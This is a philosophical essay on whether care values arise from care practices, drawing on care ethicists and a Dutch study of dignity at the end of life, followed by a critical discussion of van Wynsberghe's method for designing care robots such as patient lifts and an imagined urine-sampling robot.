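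Chadha-Sridhar also leaves open whether the description of care can be separated from approval of it. If it can, the intention to meet needs unites care, and the reasons for valuing it must come from elsewhere, perhaps from one of the single principles that other care ethicists have proposed. If it can't, we can't identify care without grasping why people value it. The philosopher Simon Kirchin illustrates this with an anthropologist who learns from a local guide which acts a society calls kind. Once the guide leaves, she won't be able to classify new acts unless she has understood the point of grouping the earlier ones together.

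### Bowden's refusal to define care

Peta Bowden's book *Caring* examines the practices of mothering, friendship, nursing and citizenship instead of defining care. Held describes her approach as Wittgensteinian. Ludwig Wittgenstein thought that games are linked by overlapping similarities rather than by one feature they all share, and the same may be true of care. A mother and her small child are very unequal, while friends are roughly equal and choose each other. Nurses are paid to look after strangers, and most fellow citizens never meet.

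Chadha-Sridhar's description fits nursing well but friendship rather badly. Friends meet each other's needs, but they spend much of their time simply enjoying each other's company. If care has no common core, the number of values in it may also vary between practices. Personal development is central to raising a child but matters much less in nursing someone who is dying. Walsh's five values might then suit the care of Helen's father but suit friendship poorly.

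On this view, only similarities between practices unify care. Those similarities may be enough for people to apply what they learn in one practice to another, as when a nurse draws on her experience of friendship to put a patient at ease. But Bowden still needed some idea of what care is to choose these four practices over, say, tax collecting. Without a definition, it is also harder to claim that Grace and her colleague, laughing with the front door open, were not really caring for the old man. A critic could still say that they cared for him badly by the standards of home care, but would have to explain where those standards come from.

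## Whether care values exist apart from the people giving and receiving care

If no definition of care supplies the standards for care, they might come from the people who give and receive it. Van Wynsberghe holds a view of this kind. *Emotional Labor and the Problem of Exploitation in Roboticized Care Practices* (Liedo, Van Grunsven and Marin, 2024) quotes her fuller definition of a care practice, which covers the attitudes, actions and interactions of everyone and everything involved in care, when these combine to make care values manifest. She counts devices as actors too, so when a nurse washes a patient on the ward, the curtain also counts as an actor.

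Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe (*When Should We Use Care Robots?*, 2015) give the example of a nurse who closes the curtain before washing a patient in bed. They write that she makes privacy and dignity real by doing so. This could mean that these values already existed and she put them into practice, as a builder carries out a plan. It could also mean that her act brought them into existence, as two friends create an agreement by agreeing.

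### Four readings

The claim that care values arise only through interaction can be a claim about knowledge, realisation, content or creation:

1. Knowledge: people can discover care values only by giving care, receiving it or watching it closely.
2. Realisation: privacy is valuable anyway, but patients have it only when someone does something such as closing the curtain.
3. Content: "privacy" is an almost empty word until a nurse and a patient work out what it requires for him, in this bed, this morning.
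4. Creation: there would be no such value as a patient's privacy if nobody gave or received care.

The idea that practices create values would explain the other three claims, but none of those claims is much evidence that practices create values. For comparison, doctors learn about a disease only from patients, but they don't create the disease.

Ruddick comes closest to the claim about knowledge, because she holds that outsiders to a practice have no right to criticise it. Randall says, more mildly, that the moral value of attentiveness becomes apparent only in relations between two or more people, and that without such relations we would not know that attentiveness was a good trait to develop.

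Van Wynsberghe's definition fits realisation best. She describes care activities as the vehicle for realising care values, and a vehicle normally carries something that already exists. But she also makes the claim about content. *Understanding the complexity of care in context*, her set of slides for engineers, lists values from the World Health Organization, such as patient safety and human dignity, and from a nursing home's mission statement, such as compassion and accountability. She says that abstract values like these take on meaning only in context, among particular people. Moving from a hospital to someone's home can change how people interpret and prioritise a value.

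Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe also mention, in passing, care values that "come into being through the practice". Read literally, this means that the practice creates the values. It would be odd for van Wynsberghe to believe this, because she judges every care practice by the four elements she takes from Tronto, including practices that don't meet them. If the value of privacy came into being only when a nurse closed the curtain, a nurse who left it open would not be failing to respect privacy.

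### Tinkering

In 2010, Annemarie Mol, Ingunn Moser and Jeannette Pols published an edited collection of studies about care in clinics, homes and farms. They describe much of what carers do as tinkering. Oute and Rudge (2019), in *Tinkering with care values in public and private organizations*, explain tinkering as the way professionals continually balance competing concerns, without moving in a straight line from a problem to a decision.

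On Monday, for example, the nurse closes the curtain, and the man at the basin has a dizzy spell that nobody sees. On Tuesday she leaves a gap so that she can watch him, but a visitor looks in. On Wednesday she turns his stool so that his back is to the gap. He now has reasonable privacy and safety, though nobody has decided which matters more.

This supports the claim about content, because nobody could have worked out Wednesday's arrangement by thinking about the word "privacy". It doesn't support creation, because the nurse changed the arrangement on Tuesday and again on Wednesday after it had left the man without something he ought to have had. A defender of creation could answer that people's aims change as they tinker. The man may find that he minds the gap less than he expected, so that less privacy is now enough for him. But a change in how much privacy he wants gives us no reason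 to think that his privacy didn't matter on Monday.

Klingenberg and Pelletier, whose study Oute and Rudge also summarise, make a bolder claim. They observed selection events at three British universities, where staff chose nursing students partly for their values, and interviewed the people involved. They concluded that care values are not static and that participants' changing interactions produce them. This may be a good account of how a panel comes to believe that an applicant is compassionate. But the panel could be mistaken about her, so the interview didn't produce the compassion it was looking for. The interview also couldn't have settled whether compassion is a good quality in a nurse.

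### The Dutch study of dignity

Some of the most detailed evidence comes from the Netherlands. In *The particularity of dignity*, Pols, Pasveer and Willems (2017) held two focus groups of two and a half hours each, one with five doctors and one with six specialised nurses. The researchers asked participants to think beforehand of end-of-life cases in which dignity had been at stake. They wanted detailed descriptions of what people did, thought and felt, and of the equipment and rooms involved. They aimed to see how dignity comes about in practice rather than to define it.

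Pols and colleagues call dignity in one patient's death a "relational achievement", one that involved the machines and the room as well as the people. An oncologist described the patient, a man with incurable cancer whose doctors discovered that they had misdiagnosed the type and that another treatment gave him an almost 50 per cent chance of a cure. During the treatment his lungs filled up and then his kidneys failed, and the doctors and his family agreed to stop. The oncologist thought an intensive care unit was no place to die, but called this death very dignified. Family and friends filled the cubicle, and no white coats were visible. The staff had switched off the monitor because everyone kept looking at it to see whether he had died.

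A general practitioner described a man in his sixties who was dying of lung cancer at home. His partner was living in the country illegally, and he refused to go anywhere else because she would then have to leave. They had not paid their bills, so the gas and electricity went off and his adjustable bed stopped working. Labour rules kept the home-care nurses away, even after the upstairs neighbours lent some electricity for the bed. The couple lived by candlelight with a gas stove for heat. The GP and his staff visited often, helped to clean the bed and tried to persuade the municipality to restore the power. The GP thought it was a very undignified setting to die in, and that the only good thing was that the couple were together.

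Pols and colleagues see more dignity here than the GP did. They argue that an action can be good even if it doesn't achieve the good it aims at, and that the staff's refusal to give up was a sign of dignity.

They also think that carers see their own dignity reflected in their patients' dignity. A hospital nurse cried as she described the death of a woman she called Mrs Moritz. Mrs Moritz's son shouted at the nurse to fetch a drain for the mucus in his mother's mouth. The nurse believed the drain would only make things worse, and while she was putting it together, Mrs Moritz died with nobody looking after her.

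In the last case the people involved disagreed about what dignity required. A man from North Africa with advanced Parkinson's disease weighed about 35 kilos and could no longer speak. About once a week he pulled out his feeding tube, and several people had to hold him down to put it back. The nursing home's staff found this terrible and wanted to stop doing it. His son insisted on the tube because his father had told him about six months earlier that he wanted any treatment that would prolong his life. Neither side persuaded the other. The son began taking his father across the road to an emergency doctor, who replaced the tube without qualms. The family agreed to more painkillers and sedatives. The nurses washed the father in pairs to avoid hurting him, kept him covered and asked the family to bring African music. His imam came twice a week to pray with him.

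The sample is small, and the researchers interviewed no patients or relatives. The son's view, for example, comes from a geriatrician who disagreed with him. The professionals also chose these cases because they cared about them, so it is not surprising that their engagement stands out. The study is better evidence of what dignity means to these doctors and nurses than of what it meant to the people who died.

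The cases support the claim about realisation more clearly than the claim about content. Switching off a monitor and covering a body are ways of giving someone a dignified death, and they depend on other people. But the son and the staff settled only what everyone would do about the tube, not what dignity required. Pols and colleagues say that there were two dignities, respecting a man's last wish and not hurting him, and that people worked with both. Yet the two sides seem to have disagreed about what would be best for one man, which is hard to explain if each was talking only about its own kind of dignity.

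Pols and colleagues come close to the claim about creation when they say that people in these cases emerged as beings who value things and engage with what they value, rather than as having dignity. They contrast this with the idea that everyone has dignity simply by being human. The nursing scholar Peter Allmark wrote that health professionals can't confer dignity on patients and can only try to spare them indignities. Pols and colleagues fairly object that this principle gives carers little guidance until somebody specifies what it requires, but it could still be true.

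The GP's case also counts against the view that people create care values by giving and receiving care. He thought his patient's dignity was suffering even though everyone in the house was doing their best. He objected to the cold and the lack of nurses, and more devotion from his staff would not have changed his mind. The patient's dignity seems to have been the GP's reason for carrying on, but his persistence, though admirable, did not make up for the lack of heating.

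### Free-floating values

Another argument for tying values to practices is that values otherwise seem arbitrary. In *Constructing knowledge (2)*, Baart (2025) traces the word "value" to economics, where it meant a price. Social scientists who wanted to be objective then put morality in a separate realm of values. Over the twentieth century, people came to think of values as "free-floating, seemingly arbitrary ideas" (a phrase Baart takes from the sociologist Andrew Sayer) that individuals may choose as they see fit. On this view, a hospital might put "dignity" in its mission statement simply as a matter of preference.

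Baart is right to reject this picture. But values can have a basis other than interaction, and Sayer offers one. *Care and our relation to the world of concern* (Sayer, 2015) describes an imaginary doctor who measures your blood pressure and then refuses to tell you whether it is good or bad, because that would be a value judgement. The refusal is silly because health and illness are real conditions. Similarly, a social worker who says that someone is abusing a child is describing what is happening to the child, and anyone who didn't know that suffering was bad wouldn't understand what suffering was.

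Sayer accepts that "A is starving and B has plenty of food" does not logically entail that B ought to feed A. He thinks the force of the "ought" comes from A's body, not from logic. This doesn't establish that B has a duty, since A's hunger explains why A wants food but not why B in particular has to provide it. But the hunger is bad for A before B arrives, so the value of food is grounded in A's need and doesn't depend on anyone giving or receiving care.

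Sayer does think that relationships shape what people need. We become who we are partly through other people, and our attachments become part of our well-being, so a religious person can't flourish if others prevent her from practising her religion. The imam's prayers presumably mattered to the man with Parkinson's because he had worshipped with others all his life. But he already had that need when he came to the nursing home, so the staff didn't create it, though they could meet it or ignore it.

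### Care that nobody recognises

In her first book on care, Noddings makes interaction part of the definition of a caring relation. The carer must care for the other person, and the other person must recognise that care. Recognition need not involve words or thanks, and a baby's smile can be enough. Without recognition, there is no caring relation, however hard the carer has tried.

Kittay has developed a similar idea. In *The completion of care as taking up of another's actions as care*, an interview with Potma, she preferred to say that people complete care rather than receive it, because "receiving" makes them sound passive. They complete it by taking up another person's actions as care. Engster (2026) writes in *Does Care Need Completing?* that Kittay thinks good care requires this completion, meaning that the person at least implicitly endorses the benefit the carer provides. Good care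 would then never be paternalistic, but Engster argues that her attempt to separate the two runs into serious problems. It also isn't obvious which response would count as completion if Helen's father shouts at Grace while she washes him but is pleased to be clean an hour later.

An unconscious patient is a harder case for both of them. Suppose a nurse closes the curtain around a woman in a coma, washes her and turns her to prevent sores. The woman recognises none of this and may never wake up. Most people would still say she had received good care, and that it would have been wrong to leave her naked with the curtain open.

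Van Wynsberghe says that in a care practice, the person who needs care must take part intentionally, for example by telling the carer when he has had enough to eat. People in a coma and infants can't do this. She insists that they still need and deserve care, but it follows that washing the woman in the coma is not a care practice. If care values existed only within care practices, it would be unclear why the nurse should close the curtain. Van Wynsberghe's other definition avoids this problem because it requires only that actors interact in ways that manifest care values, and doesn't mention the patient's intentions.

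The condition about intention is doubtful. Van Wynsberghe thinks that a cow meets it by walking up to a milking robot, whereas a baby who stops crying when fed does not. Yet a father who watches his baby's face, and puts the spoon down when she turns her head away, is adjusting to her response. Intentional participation may improve care when it is possible. Noddings could say the same about recognition. A nurse who looks after the woman in the coma for a year may well feel that something is missing. Recognition would then be a good that some caring relations lack, but not the source of every other value in care.

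### Care as an action that aims at a need

*Towards an Aristotelian Theory of Care* (Steyl, 2019) gives an account of care that doesn't need recognition. Steyl treats care as a type of action that aims to meet needs connected with the other person's flourishing. The idea of an action-type comes from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. In her best-known example, which Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe also use, a man is moving a handle up and down. He may be pumping water, tapping out a rhythm or doing his job, depending on how we describe what he is doing and why. In the same way, a nurse who pulls a cloth along a rail is caring for the patient if she does it to protect his privacy, but not if she does it to hide an unmade bed from the ward manager.

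If an action is caring because of its aim, it can be caring even when it fails. A nurse who closes the curtain without knowing that it has a large tear has still cared for the patient. The woman in the coma receives care because the nurse aims to meet her needs. The GP also cared for the dying man, although the house stayed cold. Steyl's account explains this without appealing to any extra dignity in the situation. Walsh, who takes a stricter view of unskilled carers, would disagree about some failures.

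Steyl's approach has the advantage of separating whether someone cared from whether she cared well. The patient behind the torn curtain is still exposed, and judging the nurse only by her aim would miss this. We therefore need further standards for judging caring actions, and an obvious one is whether they meet the patient's need. The patient must have needed privacy before the nurse reached for the curtain, because otherwise the nurse would have had nothing to aim at. Steyl's account therefore fits well with the view that carers realise values, and does not support the view that they create them.

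### The person nobody comes to

Suppose Helen's father had no children and no care agency. He falls in the bathroom and lies there for two days. The neighbour hears him calling and turns up the television. This is an obvious failure of care. Randall describes deliberate inattentiveness as negligence "in its clearest immoral form". Yet nobody is caring for him, well or badly, so if care values existed only where people give and receive care, we could not criticise the neighbour for failing to live up to them.

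The two men arguably have a relation because they live next door to each other, and its values seem to apply even when one ignores the other. But that relation then consists mainly in the fact that the neighbour could have helped. It is not an interaction, and a stranger walking past the window would have much the same relation to the man who needed help.

Someone who thinks care creates values might do better to say that these values come from the general practice of care and not from each encounter. People have looked after one another for a very long time, and have established standards that bind the neighbour whether or not he joins in. Similarly, chess players made up the rules of chess, and someone who moves a bishop like a knight breaks them even if he has never played before. This view also helps explain a Dutch controversy from 2006, mentioned by Pols and colleagues, about nursing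 homes so short of staff that they had "pyjama days", on which they did not wash or dress the residents. The public may have been outraged partly because the standard of past nursing had led people to expect better.

But people need not play chess, and its rules apply only to those who do. On this view, in a society where nobody had ever helped an old man who fell, the first man to lie on his bathroom floor would have lost nothing that mattered by the standards of care. His lying there would begin to matter only once people had started helping. It seems much more likely that they started because it was bad for him to lie there. A practice can establish who should come, such as a district nurse or a warden with a key. This is important because a neighbour might otherwise assume that helping was somebody else's job.

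### Practices that people accept

If carers and the people they care for created the values of care, it would be hard to say that they had all accepted a bad arrangement. Liedo and colleagues discuss interviews with paid carers, many of whom find great satisfaction in their bonds with clients. One home aide told a researcher that this was the only reason she stayed in the job, because it had no money or benefits. Liedo and colleagues argue that such satisfaction can hide exploitation from carers as well as from others. Employers profit from carers' devotion and keep treating them as subordinates. The aide and her client may be fond of each other and have no complaints about the care, but the arrangement could still be unjust to her.

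Some practices also promote values that few people would want to defend. In another study that Oute and Rudge summarise, Lehn-Christiansen and Holen followed 40 Danish nursing students through their clinical training. They found three "logics", concerned with relating to patients, educating students and production. Education and production dominated and reinforced each other, while relating to patients came last. If the practice creates its own values, then production is more clearly one of them than attention to patients is.

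Defenders can reply that the ward also contains the values needed to criticise it, since some nurses still take time over patients. That is true, and reformers often start from these nurses. But reformers need a reason to side with them, and it can't just be that the practice includes their way of working, because it includes the hurried way too. The obvious reason is that patients need the attention, even on wards where nobody has time to give it.

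Randall points out that values such as attentiveness stay the same while carers change their methods. This counts against an extreme version of the claim about content, in which each nurse and patient decide entirely for themselves what attentiveness means, because then no pair could fall short of it.

But the stability of care values doesn't prove that they are independent of practices. The rules of chess have also been stable for a long time, and they depend on the practice of playing chess. Some of the stability also comes from vagueness. "Notice what the patient needs" would still apply after almost any change in nursing because it leaves out nearly everything nurses have to know.

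Randall's remarks about respect are more helpful. He says that respect emerges through our interactions, but also that we respect someone because that person demands it of us, whatever we want. Respect occurs in the interaction, and the person is the reason for it. The woman in the coma can be a reason for respect although she does nothing to ask for it.

### What does depend on interaction

The claim about creation therefore fails for care values in general. It fails most plainly for safety, which the man on the bathroom floor lost without any carer being involved. It also fails for trust, even though trust can exist only between people who have some expectation of each other. A lonely man who trusts nobody lacks something worth having, so trust is valuable even before he meets someone he can trust.

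Interaction creates claims that belong to particular people. Suppose a nurse promises a patient that she will cough before she opens his curtain. He is then entitled to the cough, though he wasn't the day before and the patient in the next bed still isn't. The value of a relationship can likewise come from interaction. Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe distinguish activities that people do for a result, such as running to get somewhere, from activities whose point lies largely in doing them, such as running round a track. They think that lifting a patient out of bed is partly of the second kind. The patient learns to trust the carer as she lifts him, and their relationship has value in itself as well as making him more likely to take his medicine. This relationship could not exist without the two of them, but the reasons such relationships are good may be general.

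The claim that care values are realised only in giving and receiving care holds for attentiveness and responsiveness, since nobody can be attentive or responsive to a patient without dealing with him in some way. Privacy and safety are exceptions, because people often have them without any help. A man who can wash by himself gets privacy by shutting the bathroom door. He depends on other people for it once he can no longer manage alone, which is why privacy matters so much on a ward.

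Only a weak version of the claim about knowledge is true. The hospice nurse in the Dutch study said that when a dying patient moans, carers tend to assume he is in pain and rush off for medication, when he might be worried about what will happen to his cat. Carers could find that out by asking him, but not from a general theory of care. But Dutch newspaper readers didn't need to work in a nursing home to see what was wrong with pyjama days.

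The claim about content holds up best, within limits. A general value such as privacy leaves many details open, and often only the nurse and the patient can settle them. They may agree that a half-closed curtain is private enough, or that he would rather have company than a curtain. But they can't make it safe for him to stand when his knees are about to give way by agreeing that it is, and Grace and her colleague couldn't have made their jokes respectful that way either.

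## Designing robots around care practices

If a nurse and her patient have to work out together how much privacy he needs, the engineers who design equipment for his ward are at a disadvantage, because they make their choices years earlier and usually never meet him. Aimee van Wynsberghe has developed a method to help them. In her doctoral thesis, *Designing robots with care* (2012), she asked how people can design and introduce care robots to support the fundamental values in care. Almost any machine counts as a care robot if it is part of a care practice and assists the staff. The examples she gives with Filippo Santoni de Sio include surgical robots, a robot that delivers sheets and medication, and Paro, a companion robot shaped like a seal.

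### Value sensitive design

Van Wynsberghe started from value sensitive design, a method for taking human values into account throughout the design of a technology. Batya Friedman and other researchers have been developing the method since the 1990s. According to *About VSD*, designers carry out conceptual, empirical and technical investigations and go back and forth between them. They consider both direct stakeholders, who use the technology, and indirect stakeholders, who don't use it but are affected by it.

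Suppose engineers want to alert nurses when a patient falls at the washbasin. In the conceptual investigation, they might notice that a camera would make patients safer but invade their privacy, and that it would also film visitors. In the empirical investigation, they would ask patients, nurses and visitors what matters to them. In the technical investigation, they might discover that a pressure mat detects falls without filming anyone, so patients don't have to give up privacy for safety.

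Friedman and her colleagues offer thirteen values as a starting point, including privacy, trust, autonomy, calmness and environmental sustainability, but they don't commit the method to any ethical theory. *Toward a Clearer Process for Value Sensitive Artificial Intelligence* quotes Friedman and David Hendry's reason, that moral discourse is "rife with disagreement".

In 2011 the philosopher Noëmi Manders-Huits objected that this leaves the method without a normative foundation. Designers can use it to learn what people value, but not to decide which values they ought to promote. On a ward where nurses wash everyone by nine o'clock with the curtains open, the staff may value speed and the patients may have stopped expecting privacy. Engineers who recorded these attitudes might well install the camera. *Capability Sensitive Design for Health and Wellbeing Technologies* adds that designers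 have no way to justify trading one value for another. *A Novel Pathway for Integrating Ethics into Digital Technology Design*, which concerns devices for older people, repeats that it is hard to distinguish ethical values from users' preferences with this method.

### Care ethics as the missing foundation

In *Service robots, care ethics, and design*, van Wynsberghe uses care ethics to answer Manders-Huits. She argues that designers must promote Tronto's four elements as values, though she renames responsiveness reciprocity. On this view, the engineers have a reason to reject the camera, because nurses who leave the curtains open are inattentive to their patients even if everyone is satisfied.

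This answer depends on accepting care ethics. Van Wynsberghe says one could instead use a theory based on duties or consequences. Capability sensitive design uses the capability approach, a family of theories that includes Nussbaum's account. Care ethics is a natural choice for a hospital, but care ethicists don't agree on a list of values either. An engineer who preferred Randall's list would have to check for trust and mutual concern separately.

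Van Wynsberghe also claims, in her slides for engineers, that the four elements include or parallel all the values from the World Health Organization and from hospital guidelines. This is doubtful for patient safety and physical well-being, which are goods that care aims at rather than ways of caring well. Competent care usually keeps patients safe, but they can be hurt despite it or stay safe by luck without it, so designers have to watch for both kinds of value. She does not expect care ethics to produce verdicts by itself. In her view, designers start from roles, relationships and responsibilities, and then still have to weigh consequences and duties.

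### Describing the practice twice

Her framework has five components:

1. Context: a hospital ward, a nursing home or a private home, with its resources, routines and culture.
2. Practice: for example, lifting, bathing, feeding or delivering sheets.
3. Actors: everyone and everything that takes part, including beds and curtains.
4. Type of robot: whether it assists a carer, enables someone to do more, or replaces a carer.
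5. Manifestation of the moral elements: how attentiveness, responsibility, competence and reciprocity show themselves in this practice.

A researcher uses these components in six steps:

1. She visits the place where the practice goes on, before any robot arrives, and reads the relevant literature.
2. She describes how the care values appear in the practice, who does what, and how it connects with other practices.
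3. She describes the robot's capabilities and appearance. If there is no prototype, the design team speculates about what the robot ought to be able to do.
4. She describes the practice again with the robot in it, from observation if possible. If there are several prototypes, she describes the practice with each.
5. She compares these descriptions, looking at roles and responsibilities, relations between people, new interactions with the robot, and the care values.
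6. She recommends changes to the design, to the way people introduce the robot, or to policy.

A team can use the method backward to evaluate a robot that already exists, at least as a prototype. By then engineers may be able to make only small changes, though the results can still guide hospitals and regulators. The team can also use the method forward, starting from a practice in which people need help and working out what sort of robot would provide it. At that stage the team can still change the whole interface, or how much the robot does on its own. Van Wynsberghe (2013) set out this forward-looking version in *A method for integrating ethics into the design of robots* so that ethicists and engineers could work together from the start.

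The researcher has to describe the practice as people carry it out, not as they would in an ideal world. Van Wynsberghe's example of lifting patients in a nursing home shows why. Even without a robot, the nurse in this home uses a mechanical lift, rather than putting her arms around the patient and talking to him as one might imagine. The nurse has to watch the remote control that works the lift, while the patient hangs too high to meet her eye, and she doesn't touch him.

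Van Wynsberghe compares this lift with two Japanese robots. RI-MAN picks patients up by itself. HAL is an exoskeleton, a powered frame that carries some of the weight while the nurse lifts the patient.

| | Mechanical lift | RI-MAN | HAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentiveness | The nurse may be attending to the remote instead of the patient | Left to the robot | Shared by nurse and patient |
| Responsibility | Shared by nurse and lift | Left to the robot | Shared by nurse and robot |
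| Competence | The lift gets the angle and speed right but has no social skill | Left to the robot | Shared by nurse and robot |
| Reciprocity | The nurse can judge how the lifting went, but the lift can't | Left to the robot | Shared by nurse and patient |

HAL does best because it restores the touch and eye contact that the older machine had removed. A comparison with an ideal nurse would have missed this improvement. Van Wynsberghe considers HAL ethically sound for hospitals and nursing homes, where patients and carers need to build trust. A patient lifted by RI-MAN may come to trust the robot and not the nurse, although he depends on her for much else. Van Wynsberghe suggests that the verdict on RI-MAN could be different in a private home.

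The entries for responsibility are puzzling. A mechanical lift can't answer for dropping someone, so it can't share responsibility as a colleague could. Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe themselves say that good care requires a moral agent capable of taking responsibility. If so, nobody is responsible when a home leaves responsibility to RI-MAN.

### Which practices the method covers

Before using the method, a researcher has to show that the practice responds to another's need and does so through reciprocal interaction, which are van Wynsberghe's two conditions for a care practice. The robot itself does not have to meet the need, as long as it contributes to how someone else meets it.

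The first condition excludes a robot that tends a bar, because people don't need beer the way they need water. But van Wynsberghe doesn't choose a theory of well-being, so she allows that entertainment or sex might be needs. The second condition excludes a robot that dances without regard to its audience. It also excludes weeding, vacuuming and washing windows, because the things being tended can't deliberately indicate that the work is sufficient. Tronto thinks that people can care for things, but van Wynsberghe considers repairing a machine a skilled practice rather than a care practice.

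These conditions are hard to apply consistently. She thinks the method can evaluate robots that deliver pizza, yet people hardly need pizza more than beer. The second condition also excludes people who can't take part intentionally, such as the unconscious patients nurses lift and babies with cancer, so the method would not cover some of the nursing for which she devised it.

She also writes in a note that both the carer and the person cared for must act with intention, and that technology can't. If so, no robot can be the carer in a care practice. But in her example of the cow that comes to be milked, the carer is a robot.

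The simplest solution would be to drop reciprocity as a condition for using the method but keep it as one of the four elements for judging the practice. A researcher could then study how a robot lifts an unconscious patient and record that reciprocity is missing.

Van Wynsberghe distinguishes four effects that a robot can have on reciprocity. A robot can leave reciprocity unchanged, as when it delivers supplies round an office, or strengthen it, as when a telepresence robot helps distant colleagues talk to each other. It can also weaken or abolish reciprocity, as when it replaces a waiter. Finally, a robot with enough artificial intelligence to recognise and respond to a person's changing needs might become a partner in the interaction. She advises designers to aim for one of the first two effects and leaves the last for future work.

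### What an activity is for

Engineers need more than a detailed description of a practice to decide which parts of it a machine may take over. Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe propose asking what the point of the activity is, an approach they borrow from the debate about performance-enhancing technologies.

They call an activity goal-directed if people do it mainly for a result, as when a surgeon operates to restore a patient's health. They call it practice-oriented if its point lies mainly in doing it, as with reading a novel or having a drink with friends. Someone who read only a summary would learn the novel's story but miss the point of reading it.

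This explains why an enhancement can be welcome in one activity and objectionable in another. A drug that steadied a surgeon's hands would serve the point of the operation. Motorised shoes would get a runner round the track sooner but defeat the point of the race. If a technology would interfere with the point of an activity, and we value that point, we have a reason not to use the technology there, though other reasons may outweigh this one.

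Most activities are goal-directed in some respects and practice-oriented in others, and people can describe the same activity in more or less detail. Children in a courtyard and professionals in an NBA final are all playing basketball, but once we describe their rules, skill and training, it is natural to say they are playing two different games. Similarly, a nursing task may look goal-directed under one description and practice-oriented under another. A care practice can therefore include goal-directed parts.

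### Lifting a patient

A robot might be better than a nurse at the transport part of lifting, which is raising the patient safely out of bed, at the right angle and speed and with the right force, and setting him down in his wheelchair. But lifting is also a care practice in which the nurse makes eye contact with the patient, talks to him, checks his neurological and physical condition, and shows him that he can trust her, and a machine that only moved him would do none of this.

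Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe think both descriptions are legitimate. Someone who sees lifting as a way of getting to the bathroom may want a machine that lets him do it himself rather than a compassionate helper. Another person may value the contact and refuse a robot even if it is safer. Neither has misunderstood what lifting is, so Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe would leave the choice to the patient.

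They accept some limits on following people's preferences. A nursing home has many staff working by complicated rules, so it can't always do what each resident prefers. A robot should not drop a competent person over a high balcony because he asks it to, and neither should a human helper who respects his autonomy. They also worry that once nursing homes have bought robots, pressure to save money will lead them to use the robots on everyone. Residents have a real choice only if enough staff remain to lift those who refuse the machine.

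The conclusion is sensible, but the existence of two legitimate descriptions isn't enough to establish it. A nurse might also have a reasonable view of lifting and want to do it by hand. The patient should usually decide because it is his body and his life, which is an appeal to autonomy. Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe welcome this, since they want to make room for values that care ethicists have tended to downplay. But van Wynsberghe had turned to care ethics to identify which values count. If designers also need to take autonomy from elsewhere, Tronto's four elements don't fully answer Manders-Huits.

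Even if a patient thinks of lifting as mere transport, it can give a nurse a chance to examine him. If she lifts him by hand, she may notice that his left leg is weaker than it was yesterday, which she may miss if a machine lifts him. He can reasonably accept that loss, but then somebody should plan another time to examine him.

Leaving the choice to the patient also works only for people who can choose. The man at the basin, who wants to wash himself, could decide he would rather operate a lift than have a nurse hold him. Helen's father might agree to the machine one day and be terrified of it the next. Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe discuss the autonomy of mentally competent patients, so they offer little guidance about Helen's father or the many nursing-home residents who have dementia.

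### Collecting urine samples

The second case leads to a firmer conclusion. Hospitals test the urine of children having chemotherapy for toxins from the treatment. A nurse collects the sample in the child's bathroom, which can embarrass the child and is dangerous for the nurse, because the toxins can pass through skin. Nurses often don't have time to put on protective clothing, so they take the risk.

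This activity also has a practice-oriented side, since it is a chance for the child to see a nurse. But a nurse can be attentive to a child without handling urine, whereas a patient and nurse build trust during the lift itself. Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe therefore argue that a robot can do the hazardous part, as long as the nurse stays connected to the rest of the activity.

Van Wynsberghe imagined a robot for this purpose, the "wee-bot". It travels to the child's room by itself, but goes no further until the nurse confirms that she is there. It then enters the bathroom and takes the sample from the toilet or waste bin, without being attached to the child. It returns to the nurse, checks again that she is present, and tells her that it has the sample. She can send the robot to the laboratory, or have it analyze the sample and send the results to the oncologist. In either case, she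 knows that the sample has been collected and is responsible for making sure the oncologist gets the results.

An engineer concerned only with efficiency would probably have left the nurse out. Requiring her presence makes it clear who is accountable, because a particular person has to send the sample on. It does less to ensure attentiveness, since she could confirm she is there without looking at the child.

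The requirement may also be hard to meet. Nurses who don't have time to put on protective clothing would have to wait for a robot. If the hospital gave them that time, they could use it to put the clothing on, though the robot would still keep them further from the toxins. The hazardous part may also not be entirely separable from the rest of the work. For example, a nurse in the bathroom might notice that the child has been sick, which a robot that collects only urine would not report. A researcher should find out such things by watching nurses in the first step. But the wee-bot is imaginary, and *From care practices to speculative vignettes* reports that no known empirical study had followed van Wynsberghe's method.

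### Judging the practice with the robot in it

If care values belong to the practice, we should evaluate the practice with the robot in it, not the robot alone. The wee-bot keeps a nurse involved on a ward that has enough nurses, but on an understaffed ward the same robot might sit in the corridor while the child's test is delayed. *From Moral Will to Moral Skill* describes evaluations in which people judged identical robot behaviour differently in different care settings.

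This conclusion holds because a patient's privacy, or the attention he gets, depends on what people and devices do together. It does not require the doubtful claim that practices create care values.

Engineers can still judge some aspects of a robot before it is in use. A lift whose straps often break is unsafe in every nursing home, and they can discover this by testing it in a laboratory with a sack of sand. Tests on the robot alone can show that it is unfit for care, but passing them doesn't show that it will make care good.

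Some robots create a new practice. Van Wynsberghe gives the example of one that guides an elderly person round a shop. She says such cases have no earlier practice for comparison, so the researcher should judge the new one directly by the four elements. But the elderly person presumably did something before the robot arrived. The robot may have replaced an afternoon of shopping with a daughter, or it may have given back some independence to someone who used to stay at home.

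Comparing a robot with existing care can also make the robot look too good. If a home has so few staff that residents lie in bed until noon, having RI-MAN lift them at eight would be an improvement, but hiring another nurse would be too.

### Emotional labour and exploitation

In 2024 Liedo and colleagues argued that van Wynsberghe's method neglects the conditions in which paid carers work. They start from emotional labour, the sociologist Arlie Hochschild's term for managing one's feelings as part of a job so that customers feel a certain way. Hochschild mainly studied flight attendants, whose employers expected them to show feelings they might not have. Carers differ because responding to people's feelings is part of good care. But others can still exploit carers by benefiting from this work in ways that harm the carers' interests.

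Liedo and colleagues accept that van Wynsberghe takes emotions seriously, since the bond between nurse and patient is central to her account of lifting patients. But they object that she focuses on what the nurse's emotional work does for the patient and says too little about what it demands of the nurse.

They explain the exploitation with Tronto's idea of privileged irresponsibility. Some people avoid care work because they have supposedly contributed in another way, like a husband who thinks his salary excuses him from looking after the children. A hospital could likewise treat buying a robot as its contribution and leave pay and staffing as they are.

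They think the wee-bot would help by sparing nurses a dangerous task. But nurses do that task unprotected because they are committed to their patients, and the hospital relies on this commitment. The hospital could keep relying on it in other ways after the robot arrived, while believing the problem had been dealt with. The robot might also give nurses new emotional work, such as helping children get used to it.

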